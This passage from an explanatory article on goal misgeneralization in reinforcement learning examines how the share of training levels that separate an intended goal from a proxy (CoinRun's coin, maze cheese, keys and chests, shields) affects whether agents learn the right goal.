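# How much training diversity stops an agent from learning the wrong goal

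## What is goal misgeneralization, and what kinds of training diversity could prevent it?

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018). The player's character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. Only collecting the coin earns a reward, which is fixed. The level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

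Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent became good at reaching it. They then placed the coin at random accessible spots in new levels. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had always led to the coin during training, and the agent had learned to go right.

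The training method here is reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that it collects more reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it observes. Its return is the sum of its rewards over one attempt at a level, usually with later rewards discounted. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 per time step, so a coin 500 steps away counts for about 61 percent as much as one the agent can reach immediately.

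A level is one instance of the game, with its own layout and object positions. A program builds each level from a random number, a technique called procedural generation. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) applied it to Procgen, a suite of 16 games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The generators vary the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Langosco and colleagues took their version of CoinRun from Procgen.

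Researchers who use these games usually test an agent on new levels from the same generator, which shows whether its skill carries over to unfamiliar layouts. Moving the coin tests the agent outside the training distribution, because the training generator never puts a coin in the middle of a level, however many levels it produces.

### Wrong goals and lost skills

Agents often do badly outside their training distribution. Most of these cases are capability failures, in which the agent acts incompetently in a new situation, for example by dying or getting stuck. In goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues define it, the agent still acts capably in the new environment but earns little reward because it appears to be optimizing some other reward. The intended goal is the one the training process rewards, which in CoinRun is getting the coin. A proxy goal is another goal that leads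 to nearly the same behaviour in most of training but not elsewhere, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level.

To tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path averaged over agents that each seek some goal. p_dev(τ) is the same probability averaged over "devices", meaning policies that nobody has optimized for anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The researchers tried this on simulated paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The probability of being goal-seeking was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they struck one memorized route.

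The test works in a small grid but is hard to apply beyond one. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable. For CoinRun, they count outcomes instead. They record a wrong goal if the agent reaches the end without the coin, and a capability failure if it dies or gets stuck.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that covers any learning system, but adds the condition that the system must be *able* to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do so. Suppose the moved coin sat on a ledge that the agent lacked the skill to climb. If the agent ran confidently to the end of the level, its behavior could still qualify as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues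 would class it as a capability failure, which seems right, since a better goal would not have helped. Neither definition requires the agent to have a desire or an explicit representation of a goal in its network.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a single agent that fails in both ways. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know, and in training a partner bot shows it the correct order. When the researchers turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully follows it around the obstacles and scores worse than if it had stood still, because it accumulates negative reward.

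None of this involves a mistake in the reward, since CoinRun rewards the agent only for getting the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin agent to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers give the system a goal that is a poor stand-in for what they want. More recent definitions keep the same core idea. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate it formally for agents that are optimal in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as part of the wider problem of predicting an agent's later goals from its training history.

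### Diversity on both sides of the problem

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but correlate much less, or not at all, in the new environment.

The condition about skills means that diversity helps to create the problem as well as to solve it. An agent with too little variety in its training tends to memorize action sequences and fails when something changes. Varying the layouts fixes this, but also makes the agent competent enough to pursue the wrong goal. Advice to "train on more diverse data" is therefore close to useless unless it specifies what should vary.

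Both conditions are easily met. Langosco and colleagues point out that almost every real-world problem calls for diverse training and that proxies are common in complex environments. Even when both conditions hold, an agent may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on what the network and the training algorithm pick up most easily. Whoever chooses the data can still weaken the correlation between the proxy and the intended goal by including levels in which the two differ.

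### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines such levels exactly. One of its environments is a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese, modelled on a maze in which Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner. The 2025 maze has 13 by 13 squares, with walls placed at random on about a quarter of them. The mouse can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 128 steps. In most training levels the cheese is in the top left corner, so the proxy goal is to go to that corner, although reaching it earns no reward in itself.

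Let θ be a level, π a policy, R the intended goal and R̃ the proxy goal, with both goals written as reward functions. The expected return of π in θ under the intended goal is

Vᴿ(π; θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. Write Π\*(θ) for the set of policies with the highest expected return in θ under R, and Π̃\*(θ) for the set of policies with the highest expected return under R̃. The level is non-distinguishing if

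Π̃\*(θ) ⊆ Π\*(θ).

In words, every best policy for the proxy goal is also a best policy for the intended goal. The level is distinguishing if some policy π in Π̃\*(θ) falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen constant C ≥ 0:

max over π′ of Vᴿ(π′; θ) − Vᴿ(π; θ) > C.

The left-hand side is the policy's regret in that level, the gap between its return and the best possible return there. With C = 0, every level falls into one class or the other. A larger C leaves some levels in between, where pursuing the proxy reduces the return only slightly.

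When the cheese is in the top left corner, the level is non-distinguishing. A shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese, so a corner-seeking policy earns the maximum reward and training gives no signal to change it. If the cheese is somewhere else, ten steps from the mouse, a policy that walks to the corner and stays there is still optimal for the proxy goal but earns nothing. The best policy earns γ⁹, or about 0.91 if γ is 0.99, so the corner-seeking policy's regret is also γ⁹.

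The distinguishing fraction, α, is the share of training levels that are distinguishing. The original CoinRun agent trained at α = 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set α by mixing levels from two generators, one for non-distinguishing levels and one for distinguishing levels, in proportions 1 − α and α. Their standard training method is domain randomization, which draws a new batch of levels from one fixed distribution in each round of training. Distinguishing levels therefore appear at the rate α throughout training, however badly the agent does on them.

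The true α can be slightly lower than the nominal α, which is the share of levels in which the experimenters randomized the goal's position. The difference arises because some of those levels are non-distinguishing. Cheese placed on a random square of the 13-by-13 maze lands in the corner about once in 169 times. Walls also sometimes cut the cheese off from the mouse, in which case every policy earns zero.

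A level counts as distinguishing if *some* best policy for the proxy goal does badly there, but a particular agent pursuing the proxy may still do well by luck. This problem matters more in CoinRun. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent whose training coins were all at the right-hand end still got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, because it kept moving right and often ran into the coin without seeking it. If this happens during training, the agent collects its reward and isn't pushed away from the proxy goal.

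### Three meanings of diversity

Experimenters can vary the number of different levels, the distinguishing fraction or the placement range. All three are called diversity, but increasing one may leave another unchanged.

Work on capability usually measures training diversity by the number of different levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply, and found that an agent must see thousands of layouts before it copes with new ones. But the coin was at the far right of every level, so even the unlimited supply had an α of zero. Langosco and colleagues also report that layout diversity alone was not enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in their agents.

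The distinguishing fraction measures how often the training data contradict the proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues roughly varied this fraction by randomizing the coin's position in different percentages of CoinRun training levels. Goal generalization improved greatly when they randomized it in just 2 percent of the levels.

The placement range is the part of the level where the goal object can appear during training. For example, Shah and colleagues trained one CoinRun agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level, and Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear within a region of adjustable size in the corner of their maze. These experiments are harder to interpret than they look because a wider range not only moves the goal further from its usual place but also raises α, since most positions in a region of several squares are not the corner itself.

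Placement range applies only when the proxy is a location. In Keys and Chests, another environment that Langosco and colleagues built, agents are rewarded for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Agents trained on levels with many chests and few keys learn to hoard keys. Placement range doesn't apply here, but α does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as approximately non-distinguishing, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as mostly distinguishing.

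### Reading a dose-response curve

This problem suits a dose-response plot like those used in pharmacology, with the amount of separating data in training on the horizontal axis and the rate of wrong-goal behaviour on the vertical axis. Each point needs its own training run, or preferably several from different random starting points. A steep drop near zero means that a few counterexamples are enough, while a curve that stays high for a long stretch means that the agent can meet many counterexamples and still pursue the proxy.

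On the vertical axis, Langosco and colleagues plot how often the agent misses a randomly placed coin and reaches the end of the level. They plot capability failures separately. They also include a baseline for a policy that cannot see the coin, because an agent that ignores coins will still hit some of them. Their agent trained without randomized coins missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline. Shah and colleagues ran a similar check on their CoinRun agent and found nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible.

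Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead plot average return on distinguishing levels. Because low return could come from either a wrong goal or incompetence, they also check that the agent does well on non-distinguishing levels and would have earned a high return under the proxy goal.

The same percentage on the horizontal axis can represent different numbers of counterexamples. Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, which the agent meets repeatedly. If every episode brings a new level, the number of different counterexamples keeps growing as training continues. The CoinRun agents that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained on an unlimited supply of levels went through about 2 million in 256 million time steps, and 2 percent of those would have been 40,000.

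## How few randomized goal placements have been enough?

In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of the training levels was enough to remove most of the wrong-goal behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found this by training several agents, varying how often the coin appeared at a random spot instead of at the right-hand end. They used their usual 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, then counted wrong-goal failures on test levels where the coin was always placed randomly.

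They trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which alternates between playing and learning. One part of the network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. Another part, the actor, chooses the actions. After each round of play, PPO makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. The network had no memory, so the agent chose each action from the current image alone.

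Langosco and colleagues present their results in a chart and describe only the 2 percent result in the text, adding that more randomization helped further. The best available figure for the size of the drop comes from a commenter called adamShimi, who read an earlier version of the chart in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) and noted that 2 percent randomization cut the frequency of wrong-goal failures to a third. This figure is approximate because it is one person's reading of a plotted curve.

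The test was also easier than the one the original coin agent failed, because the agents trained with some randomized coins had seen moved coins before and the original agent had not. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent learns from a rare kind of training level, not how it copes with a kind it has never seen.

### The invisible-coin baseline

Langosco and colleagues' baseline policy, which cannot see the coin, is a fairer starting point for judging the effect of randomization than a wrong-goal rate of 100 percent. Even the agent whose training coins never moved did better than this baseline. The researchers don't explain why, but the agent may have learned a little about coins anyway. In training, it was rewarded only when it touched a coin, so seeing a coin nearby predicted reward about as well as seeing the end wall. When the researchers mapped which parts of the image most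 affected the critic's predictions, the end wall stood out, but the coin sometimes showed up too. The critic does not choose actions, but it shares its image-processing layers with the actor, so the actor can also use whatever those layers compute about coins.

Some weaker evidence points the same way. jbkjr and Langosco examined an existing CoinRun agent with published interpretability tools and concluded that it seemed sensitive to the coin, though they could not tell exactly how. Jacob Hilton, who helped create those tools, commented that the agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version. The test images were therefore less familiar to the agent than the researchers may have realized.

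Another explanation is possible because an agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal only if it reaches the end of the level. If a coin in an unfamiliar place disrupts the agent's behavior so that it dies or gets stuck, its wrong-goal rate falls even though it never pursued the coin. An invisible coin cannot have this effect. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to count the coins the agent collected when they were visible and when they were not.

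If the agent responded weakly to coins from the start, the 2 percent result is less surprising, because the randomized levels would only have had to strengthen that response.

### What 2 percent amounts to

The count of 2,000 randomized levels is correct only if the coin stays in the same random place each time the agent returns to a level. This is the natural reading of Langosco and colleagues' phrase "training levels", and it fits the game's original design, in which a single seed number determines the whole level, as Cobbe and colleagues explain. If the program instead chose a new position at every visit, the agent would see more placements but would not encounter randomized coins more often. In either case, the true α would be slightly below 2 percent.

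The agent made many more attempts with a randomized coin than there were levels with one. Cobbe and colleagues' agents averaged about 128 time steps per attempt. At that pace, 200 million steps allow about 1.6 million attempts, or 16 per level, including about 31,000 with a randomized coin. Langosco and colleagues used Procgen's hard setting, so their attempts may have been longer and fewer. But even if every attempt had lasted the full 1,000 steps the game allows, the agent would have made 4,000 attempts with a randomized coin.

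These attempts also came at a steady rate. Langosco and colleagues list 256 games running in parallel, with a round of learning after each game has advanced 256 steps. Each round therefore covered about 65,000 steps, or roughly 500 attempts, and about 10 of those would have had a randomized coin. If the program mixed the randomized levels evenly among the others, almost every round gave the agent some evidence against going right.

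The average reward, by contrast, barely reflects the randomized levels. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023), which had never trained on moved coins, failed to get about 41 percent of them in testing. Langosco and colleagues' reward for a coin is 10. If an agent in their experiment missed coins at the same rate, then randomizing 2 percent of levels would lower its average reward by

0.02 × 0.41 × 10 ≈ 0.08

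per level. A developer who watched only the average could easily take this agent for a fully successful one.

PPO, however, learns from individual attempts, each of which earns a reward of either 10 or 0. Suppose the agent returns to a level where the coin sits on a ledge. On some visits it happens to jump and hits the coin, and on others it runs underneath and gets no reward. The algorithm then makes jumping more likely and running underneath less likely when a coin is in view. Over thousands of attempts, the agent can learn that the reward depends on the coin.

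Randomized levels may take up a larger share of training time than of attempts. In the original game, reaching the end wall does not end an attempt, so an agent that misses the coin can stay at the wall until time runs out. If the agent missed 41 percent of the randomized coins and used the full 1,000 steps each time, the randomized 2 percent of attempts would fill about 7 percent of the time steps. This is an upper estimate, since some of the misses would be early deaths, and it assumes that Langosco and colleagues kept the original rule for ending an attempt.

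The other 98 percent of levels also help the agent learn. Training on 2,000 levels alone would work poorly in CoinRun, since Cobbe and colleagues found that agents need thousands of layouts before they can handle new ones. But an agent in this experiment can learn to jump and dodge from all 100,000 levels, and it needs the 2,000 randomized ones only to learn where to go. Even that doesn't require much unlearning, because the agent starts at the left and can keep going right, making a detour when a coin comes into view.

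### More deaths along with more coins

In the 2021 chart, capability failures also became more frequent as the share of randomized coins rose, according to the commenter adamShimi, who asked the researchers why. adamShimi guessed that a modest amount of randomization teaches the agent to try something more complicated than going right before it is competent enough to do it. This is plausible because an agent pursuing the coin may have to stop, climb or turn back among obstacles that kill it on contact, which takes more skill than always running right.

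adamShimi also saw a possible clue in jbkjr and Langosco's study of what the existing agent's network detects. With the coin always at the end of the level, one learned feature picked out coins. In levels with randomized coins, several features responded to coins, some of them to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. An agent that confuses the coin with its surroundings could well blunder into a buzzsaw. But the agent in that study had never trained on randomized coins, so this is only a hint about the agents that had.

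It is unclear whether the trend also appeared in the published paper's results. Langosco and colleagues (2022) describe the fall in goal misgeneralization but do not mention a rise in capability failures. They also describe the measurement differently. In the 2021 post, the researchers measured both kinds of failure on levels with randomly placed coins. In the 2022 paper, they measured wrong-goal failures on those levels but capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end. If the deaths came from attempts to reach coins in awkward places, the 2022 method would miss most of them.

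The change also makes the main result harder to interpret, because wrong-goal failures could fall if agents collected more coins or if they died more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that randomization cut wrong-goal failures from 30 to 10 in every 100 levels but raised capability failures on the same levels from 5 to 15. Agents would then collect the coin in only 10 more levels, half the apparent improvement of 20. The published capability failures come from other levels, so readers can't use them to work out how many coins the agents collected. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to pursue the coin, and a drop to a third makes that likely, but the true gain may be smaller than the drop suggests.

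### Below 2 percent

Langosco and colleagues state no result for any share between 0 and 2 percent. If adamShimi read the chart correctly, about two-thirds of the wrong-goal failures disappear within that range. So 2 percent worked, but the minimum could be much lower. At 0.1 percent, the training set would still contain 100 levels with a randomized coin, and the agent would play them about 1,600 times. But it would meet one only about once in every two rounds of learning, compared with ten times a round at 2 percent. Whether that would be enough is unknown.

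The number of training runs behind each point is also uncertain. Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour in their experiments was consistent across multiple random seeds (runs from different random starting points), but they do not say how many they used for this series. With only one or two runs per share, a lucky run could make a small share look more effective than it is.

When the randomized levels appear in training could matter too. adamShimi asked whether they were spread throughout or all came at the beginning or the end, and nobody replied in the thread. An agent that has spent 190 million steps learning to go right might need more counterexamples than one that sees them from the start.

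Later CoinRun studies have not filled these gaps. The *CoinRun* researchers developed an agent that kept learning on levels with moved coins without reward information, which differs from adding rewarded counterexamples. Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions, not the share of randomized levels. No one appears to have published a replication of the 2 percent result in 2025 or 2026, or a test of smaller shares in CoinRun.

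The computing time needed to test smaller shares of randomized goal placements is hardly an obstacle. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on one V100, a graphics processor that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Five runs at each of ten shares below 2 percent would take 1,500 hours, or about eight days on eight such processors.

The closest recent evidence comes from other environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used small grid worlds and varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Standard training could still produce an agent with the wrong goal, even though some of its training levels contradicted that goal.

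## When are rare distinguishing levels not enough, and why?

In two of the three grid worlds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, standard training kept producing agents with the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the training levels were distinguishing levels. In the third, about 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to go to the top left corner of the maze. The other two worlds have the same maze size and 128-step limit. Cheese on a Dish adds a dish, which usually has the cheese on it. The dish's position varies between levels, so the proxy goal is to reach an object instead of a place. In the distinguishing levels, the program places the cheese and the dish independently. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either one, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish can no longer get the cheese.

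In Keys and Chests, the proxy goal is to hoard keys. With the usual 3 keys and 10 chests, the mouse needs every key, because each chest uses one up. In the distinguishing levels, with 10 keys and 3 chests, the mouse wastes time if it goes out of its way for more than 3 keys.

The researchers used PPO and domain randomization to train agents with α at 0, 1 and values from 0.00001 to 0.1. The agents' network was modelled on the one Langosco and colleagues used. The researchers then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Some test levels have no solution, so the return of the agents trained at α = 1 is the best one can expect. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7 percent of the levels from the distinguishing generator.

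| World | Training steps | Runs per setting | Share at which standard training succeeded | Distinguishing episodes at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 200 million | 8 | about 10% | at least 156,000 |
| Cheese on a Dish | 200 million | 3 | about 1% | at least 15,600 |
| Keys and Chests | 400 million | 5 | about 10% | at least 312,000 |

The last column assumes that every episode lasts the full 128 steps. Many end sooner, so the true numbers are higher.

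These thresholds are rough, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues give them only as powers of ten and the dish figure comes from three runs. More runs would have taken little compute, since each took about 40 minutes on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, or an hour for Keys and Chests.

Agents also don't switch from one goal to the other all at once. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one trained agent per setting on 122 cheese positions in a single maze. Agents trained at a higher α handled more of these positions, but some still failed at certain ones. An agent near the threshold may therefore go for the cheese in some positions but not in others.

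### Checking that the agents pursued the proxy

An agent could also get a low return on distinguishing levels because it is bad at mazes. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues first tested the agents on non-distinguishing levels, where they did well in both cheese worlds at every value of α. The researchers then scored the agents' behaviour on distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, with a reward of 1 for first reaching the corner or for reaching the dish. Agents that had low returns under the intended goal had high returns under the proxy goal, which showed that they could find their way through new mazes but went to the wrong place.

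The evidence is less direct in Keys and Chests, where the researchers found it hard to write down the proxy goal. They measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. A mouse never needs more than three keys in a level with three chests, so a larger number suggests hoarding. But the mouse automatically picks up any key it walks over, so it may have collected some spare keys only because they were on its way to a chest.

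Keys and Chests was also the only environment where agents performed poorly on non-distinguishing levels. These agents were trained at α = 1 and had never seen a level with few keys and many chests.

### Thousands of counterexamples without success

The failures at low α did not come from a complete lack of counterexamples. With at most 128 steps per episode, 200 million steps give

200,000,000 / 128 ≈ 1.56 million

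episodes or more. At α = 0.001, over 1,500 of these are distinguishing, and standard training still produced proxy-seeking agents in the cheese worlds. At α = 0.01, Cheese in the Corner supplied at least 15,600 distinguishing episodes and Keys and Chests at least 31,000, and these were also too few. The CoinRun agent trained with 2 percent randomized coins probably made between 4,000 and 31,000 attempts at levels with such coins, so the agents in the mazes failed after a similar number.

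The counterexamples were also varied, because the program generated new levels for every round of training, whereas the CoinRun agent trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 100,000.

However, distinguishing levels appeared infrequently during training. In each round, 256 games ran in parallel for 128 steps each, and PPO then updated the network 20 times on the results. If each game played one level per round, a round at α = 0.1 contained about 26 distinguishing levels, and a round at 0.01 contained two or three. At 0.001, a distinguishing level appeared about once in four rounds. At 0.0001, one appeared about once in 39 rounds, or nearly 800 updates apart. Almost all of those updates came from levels in which going to the corner or the dish was the right behavior.

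A single counterexample may also teach the agent little. A corner-seeking mouse usually earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere. PPO can then make the mouse's actions less likely, but the mouse has to find the cheese by luck to learn which other actions work. About 127 of the maze's 169 squares are free of walls, and a typical route to the corner crosses a dozen or so of them, so a randomly placed cheese should lie on the route about one time in ten. The mouse may also find the cheese by wandering after it reaches the corner.

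Luck was more common in CoinRun, where an agent that had never trained on moved coins still got 59 percent of them. This may be one reason a smaller share of distinguishing levels was enough there. But it can't be the only one, because 1 percent was enough in Cheese on a Dish, where luck plays an even smaller part. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the empty dish, so it can't go on to find the cheese by chance.

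### Why an agent with the wrong goal can survive training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a theorem about when training can end with the wrong goal, given that real training never finds a perfect policy. They assume that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the agent faces a new mix of levels in which a larger share, β, is distinguishing. C is again the shortfall that a level must exceed to count as distinguishing.

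Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, training can stop at a policy that, in the new mix, is optimal for the proxy goal but falls short on the intended goal by more than βC.

The proof constructs such a policy, π̃. In each distinguishing level, π̃ follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that fall short by more than C. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy. A single policy can do this because the agent sees the whole maze and so can tell which level it is in. Let π\* be a policy that is best for the intended goal in every level.

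By definition, π̃ earns as much as π\* in the non-distinguishing levels, so any gap in their training returns comes from the distinguishing ones:

V(π\*; training) − V(π̃; training) = α × [V(π\*; D) − V(π̃; D)],

where V is the average return under the intended goal and D stands for the distinguishing training levels. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket is at most 1 and the whole gap is at most α. If α ≤ ε, the gap is also at most ε, which means that training can stop at π̃.

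The same calculation works for the new mix, with β in place of α. The bracket is now greater than C because π̃ falls short by more than C in every distinguishing level, so the gap is greater than βC. This completes the proof.

To see this in numbers, suppose that training stops within 0.02 of the best possible return and that 1 percent of levels are distinguishing. On those levels, the best policy averages 0.95, while a corner-seeking mouse averages 0.10 because it sometimes comes across the cheese. In training, the mouse's wrong goal costs it only

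0.01 × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.0085,

which is well within the tolerance of 0.02. If every later level is distinguishing, the same mouse falls short by 0.85. With α at 0.1, the wrong goal would cost 0.085 in training, and training couldn't stop there.

In this example, the changeover comes at α = 0.02/0.85, or about 2.4 percent, slightly above ε. The condition α ≤ ε covers the worst case, in which an agent pursuing the proxy earns nothing on distinguishing levels and the best policy earns the maximum. More generally, if an agent pursuing the proxy has an average regret of Δ on distinguishing levels and does perfectly elsewhere, it can survive training whenever αΔ ≤ ε, so a smaller Δ allows it to survive at a higher α.

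The discount factor in these experiments was 0.999 per step, so ten wasted steps reduce the reward for reaching the cheese by about 1 percent. If every maze has a solution, a mouse that wastes ten steps in every level loses about as much reward as one that misses the cheese in 1 percent of levels. At α = 0.001, missing the cheese in every distinguishing level reduces average reward by only about as much as wasting one step per level. At α = 0.1, the reduction is the same as from wasting 105 steps per level, out of a limit of 128.

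As in CoinRun, such losses barely change the average return when α is low. In Cheese in the Corner, the average already includes many returns of zero, because walls block the way to the corner in about 18 percent of the non-distinguishing levels.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training *can* end with the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions over others.

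The proof works for many kinds of bad behaviour, so inductive bias matters a great deal. A mouse that behaves perfectly when the cheese is in the corner and stands still when it isn't also loses at most α in training, so training doesn't rule it out if α ≤ ε. But standing still is a capability failure, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a corner-seeking mouse instead. The experiments did produce agents that sought the proxy, probably because almost every update strengthened the habit of going to the corner or the dish, and this habit generalised to mazes where the cheese was elsewhere.

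The theorem also doesn't explain the measured thresholds on its own. The experiments in both cheese worlds used the same algorithm, the same training length and nearly the same network. In both worlds, an agent pursuing the proxy usually gets nothing on a distinguishing level. If training stopped equally far from the optimum in both, the theorem's condition would hold up to about the same α, yet the measured thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Training may have come closer to the optimum in Cheese on a Dish, or the network may have learned to pursue the corner more readily than the dish, even though the researchers gave the dish extra input channels to make it more prominent. Without measurements of ε, we can't tell which.

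Keys and Chests fits the theorem a little better. A hoarding mouse may still open all three chests, but later. If it opens each one 40 steps late, it loses 4 percent of its reward, though it loses much more if it runs out of time. Because Δ can be small, hoarding can persist at a higher α than a proxy that loses all the reward. This may help explain why 1 percent was too little there, but the result could equally come from the task being harder to learn.

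The same arithmetic gives a guarantee when α is large enough. An agent's regret can't be negative in any level, so if its average regret in training is at most ε, its average regret on the distinguishing levels is at most ε/α. If ε is 0.01 and α is 0.1, the agent can lose at most 0.1 on average in distinguishing levels, so it must be getting the cheese in most of them. If α is 0.01, the limit is 1, so the agent could miss the cheese in all of them. The guarantee covers only levels like the distinguishing ones in training, so it doesn't apply when the cheese is in a part of the maze where it never appeared in training.

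### Training for longer

Longer training should bring an agent closer to the optimum, so if the theorem describes what limits these agents, the share of distinguishing levels they need should fall as training continues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, with three runs per setting. They extended standard training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million and evaluated the agents every 100 million steps.

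At α = 0.001, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. At lower values of α, further training helped less and less. Even after 1,500 million steps, these agents did worse than most agents trained for 200 million steps with methods that deliberately select high-regret levels.

The researchers consider this result broadly consistent with the theorem. But the agents at the lowest shares may have failed because they had not yet seen enough counterexamples, which would explain the result about as well. At α = 0.001, 1,500 million steps include at least 11,700 distinguishing episodes, close to the 15,600 that were enough at α = 0.01 in 200 million steps. At α = 0.0001, the long run includes only about 1,170, fewer than the 1,560 that were too few at α = 0.001 in the original runs.

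Training an agent for 20 billion steps at α = 0.0001 could separate the two explanations. The agent would encounter 15,600 distinguishing episodes, and the run would take about 67 hours on one processor at the speed of the original runs. If the agent then pursued the cheese, the total number of distinguishing episodes would matter more than their share. If it still pursued the dish, the long gaps between those episodes would be a likely cause, since the ordinary levels in between could undo what the agent had learned from the last one.

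No single number of distinguishing episodes is enough in every world, though. In Cheese in the Corner, the same 15,600 were too few. The researchers extended training only for the dish runs, in the world where standard training already did best, so it is unknown whether longer training would lower the 10 percent thresholds in the other two worlds.

### An agent that collects too many shields

An earlier experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that even very long training may not help. Their Monster Gridworld is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Picking up a shield earns nothing. The best strategy is to collect mainly shields while monsters are around and mainly apples once they are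 gone.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and then tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. They trained ten agents for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on such short episodes has little reason to distinguish wanting shields because of the monsters from wanting them in general. In the longer test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which left the shields useless. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields anyway and got fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes, though their behaviour still fell between the intended goal and a complete preference for shields.

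Shah and colleagues stress that the training data contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since the agents sometimes earned a reward for eating apples but never for picking up a shield. The agents also had plenty of time to learn this. Each trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which point its performance had levelled off. For the agents with 25-step episodes, that is at least 120 million episodes. They were trained with V-MPO rather than PPO, so the failure is not limited to one algorithm.

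The relation αΔ ≤ ε suggests why so much training did not help. Situations without monsters were rare in the short training episodes, and going for an unnecessary shield lost little reward when they did occur, so an agent could make this mistake and still be very close to the optimal training return. For example, if the last monster disappears on step 22 of 25, an agent that goes for a shield wastes at most three steps. In a 200-step episode, the same habit can waste well over a hundred. Shah and colleagues did not measure how often the monsters disappeared in training or how much the extra shields reduced the reward, so this explanation remains untested.

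Episodes of 100 steps solved the problem. Agents trained on them behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. The grid and its objects were the same, but the longer episodes gave the agents many more steps without monsters, when chasing shields meant collecting fewer apples. Shah and colleagues did not try lengths between 25 and 100 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much monster-free time an agent needs.

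## Does it matter how far the goal is moved?

In the studies of rare counterexamples, a randomized coin or cheese could land almost anywhere in the level. A designer may not be able to place the goal so freely. If the coin can only move a little way from the end wall, training levels can contradict the proxy goal very often without the agent ever seeing a coin in the middle of a level. Placement range therefore needs to be measured separately from α.

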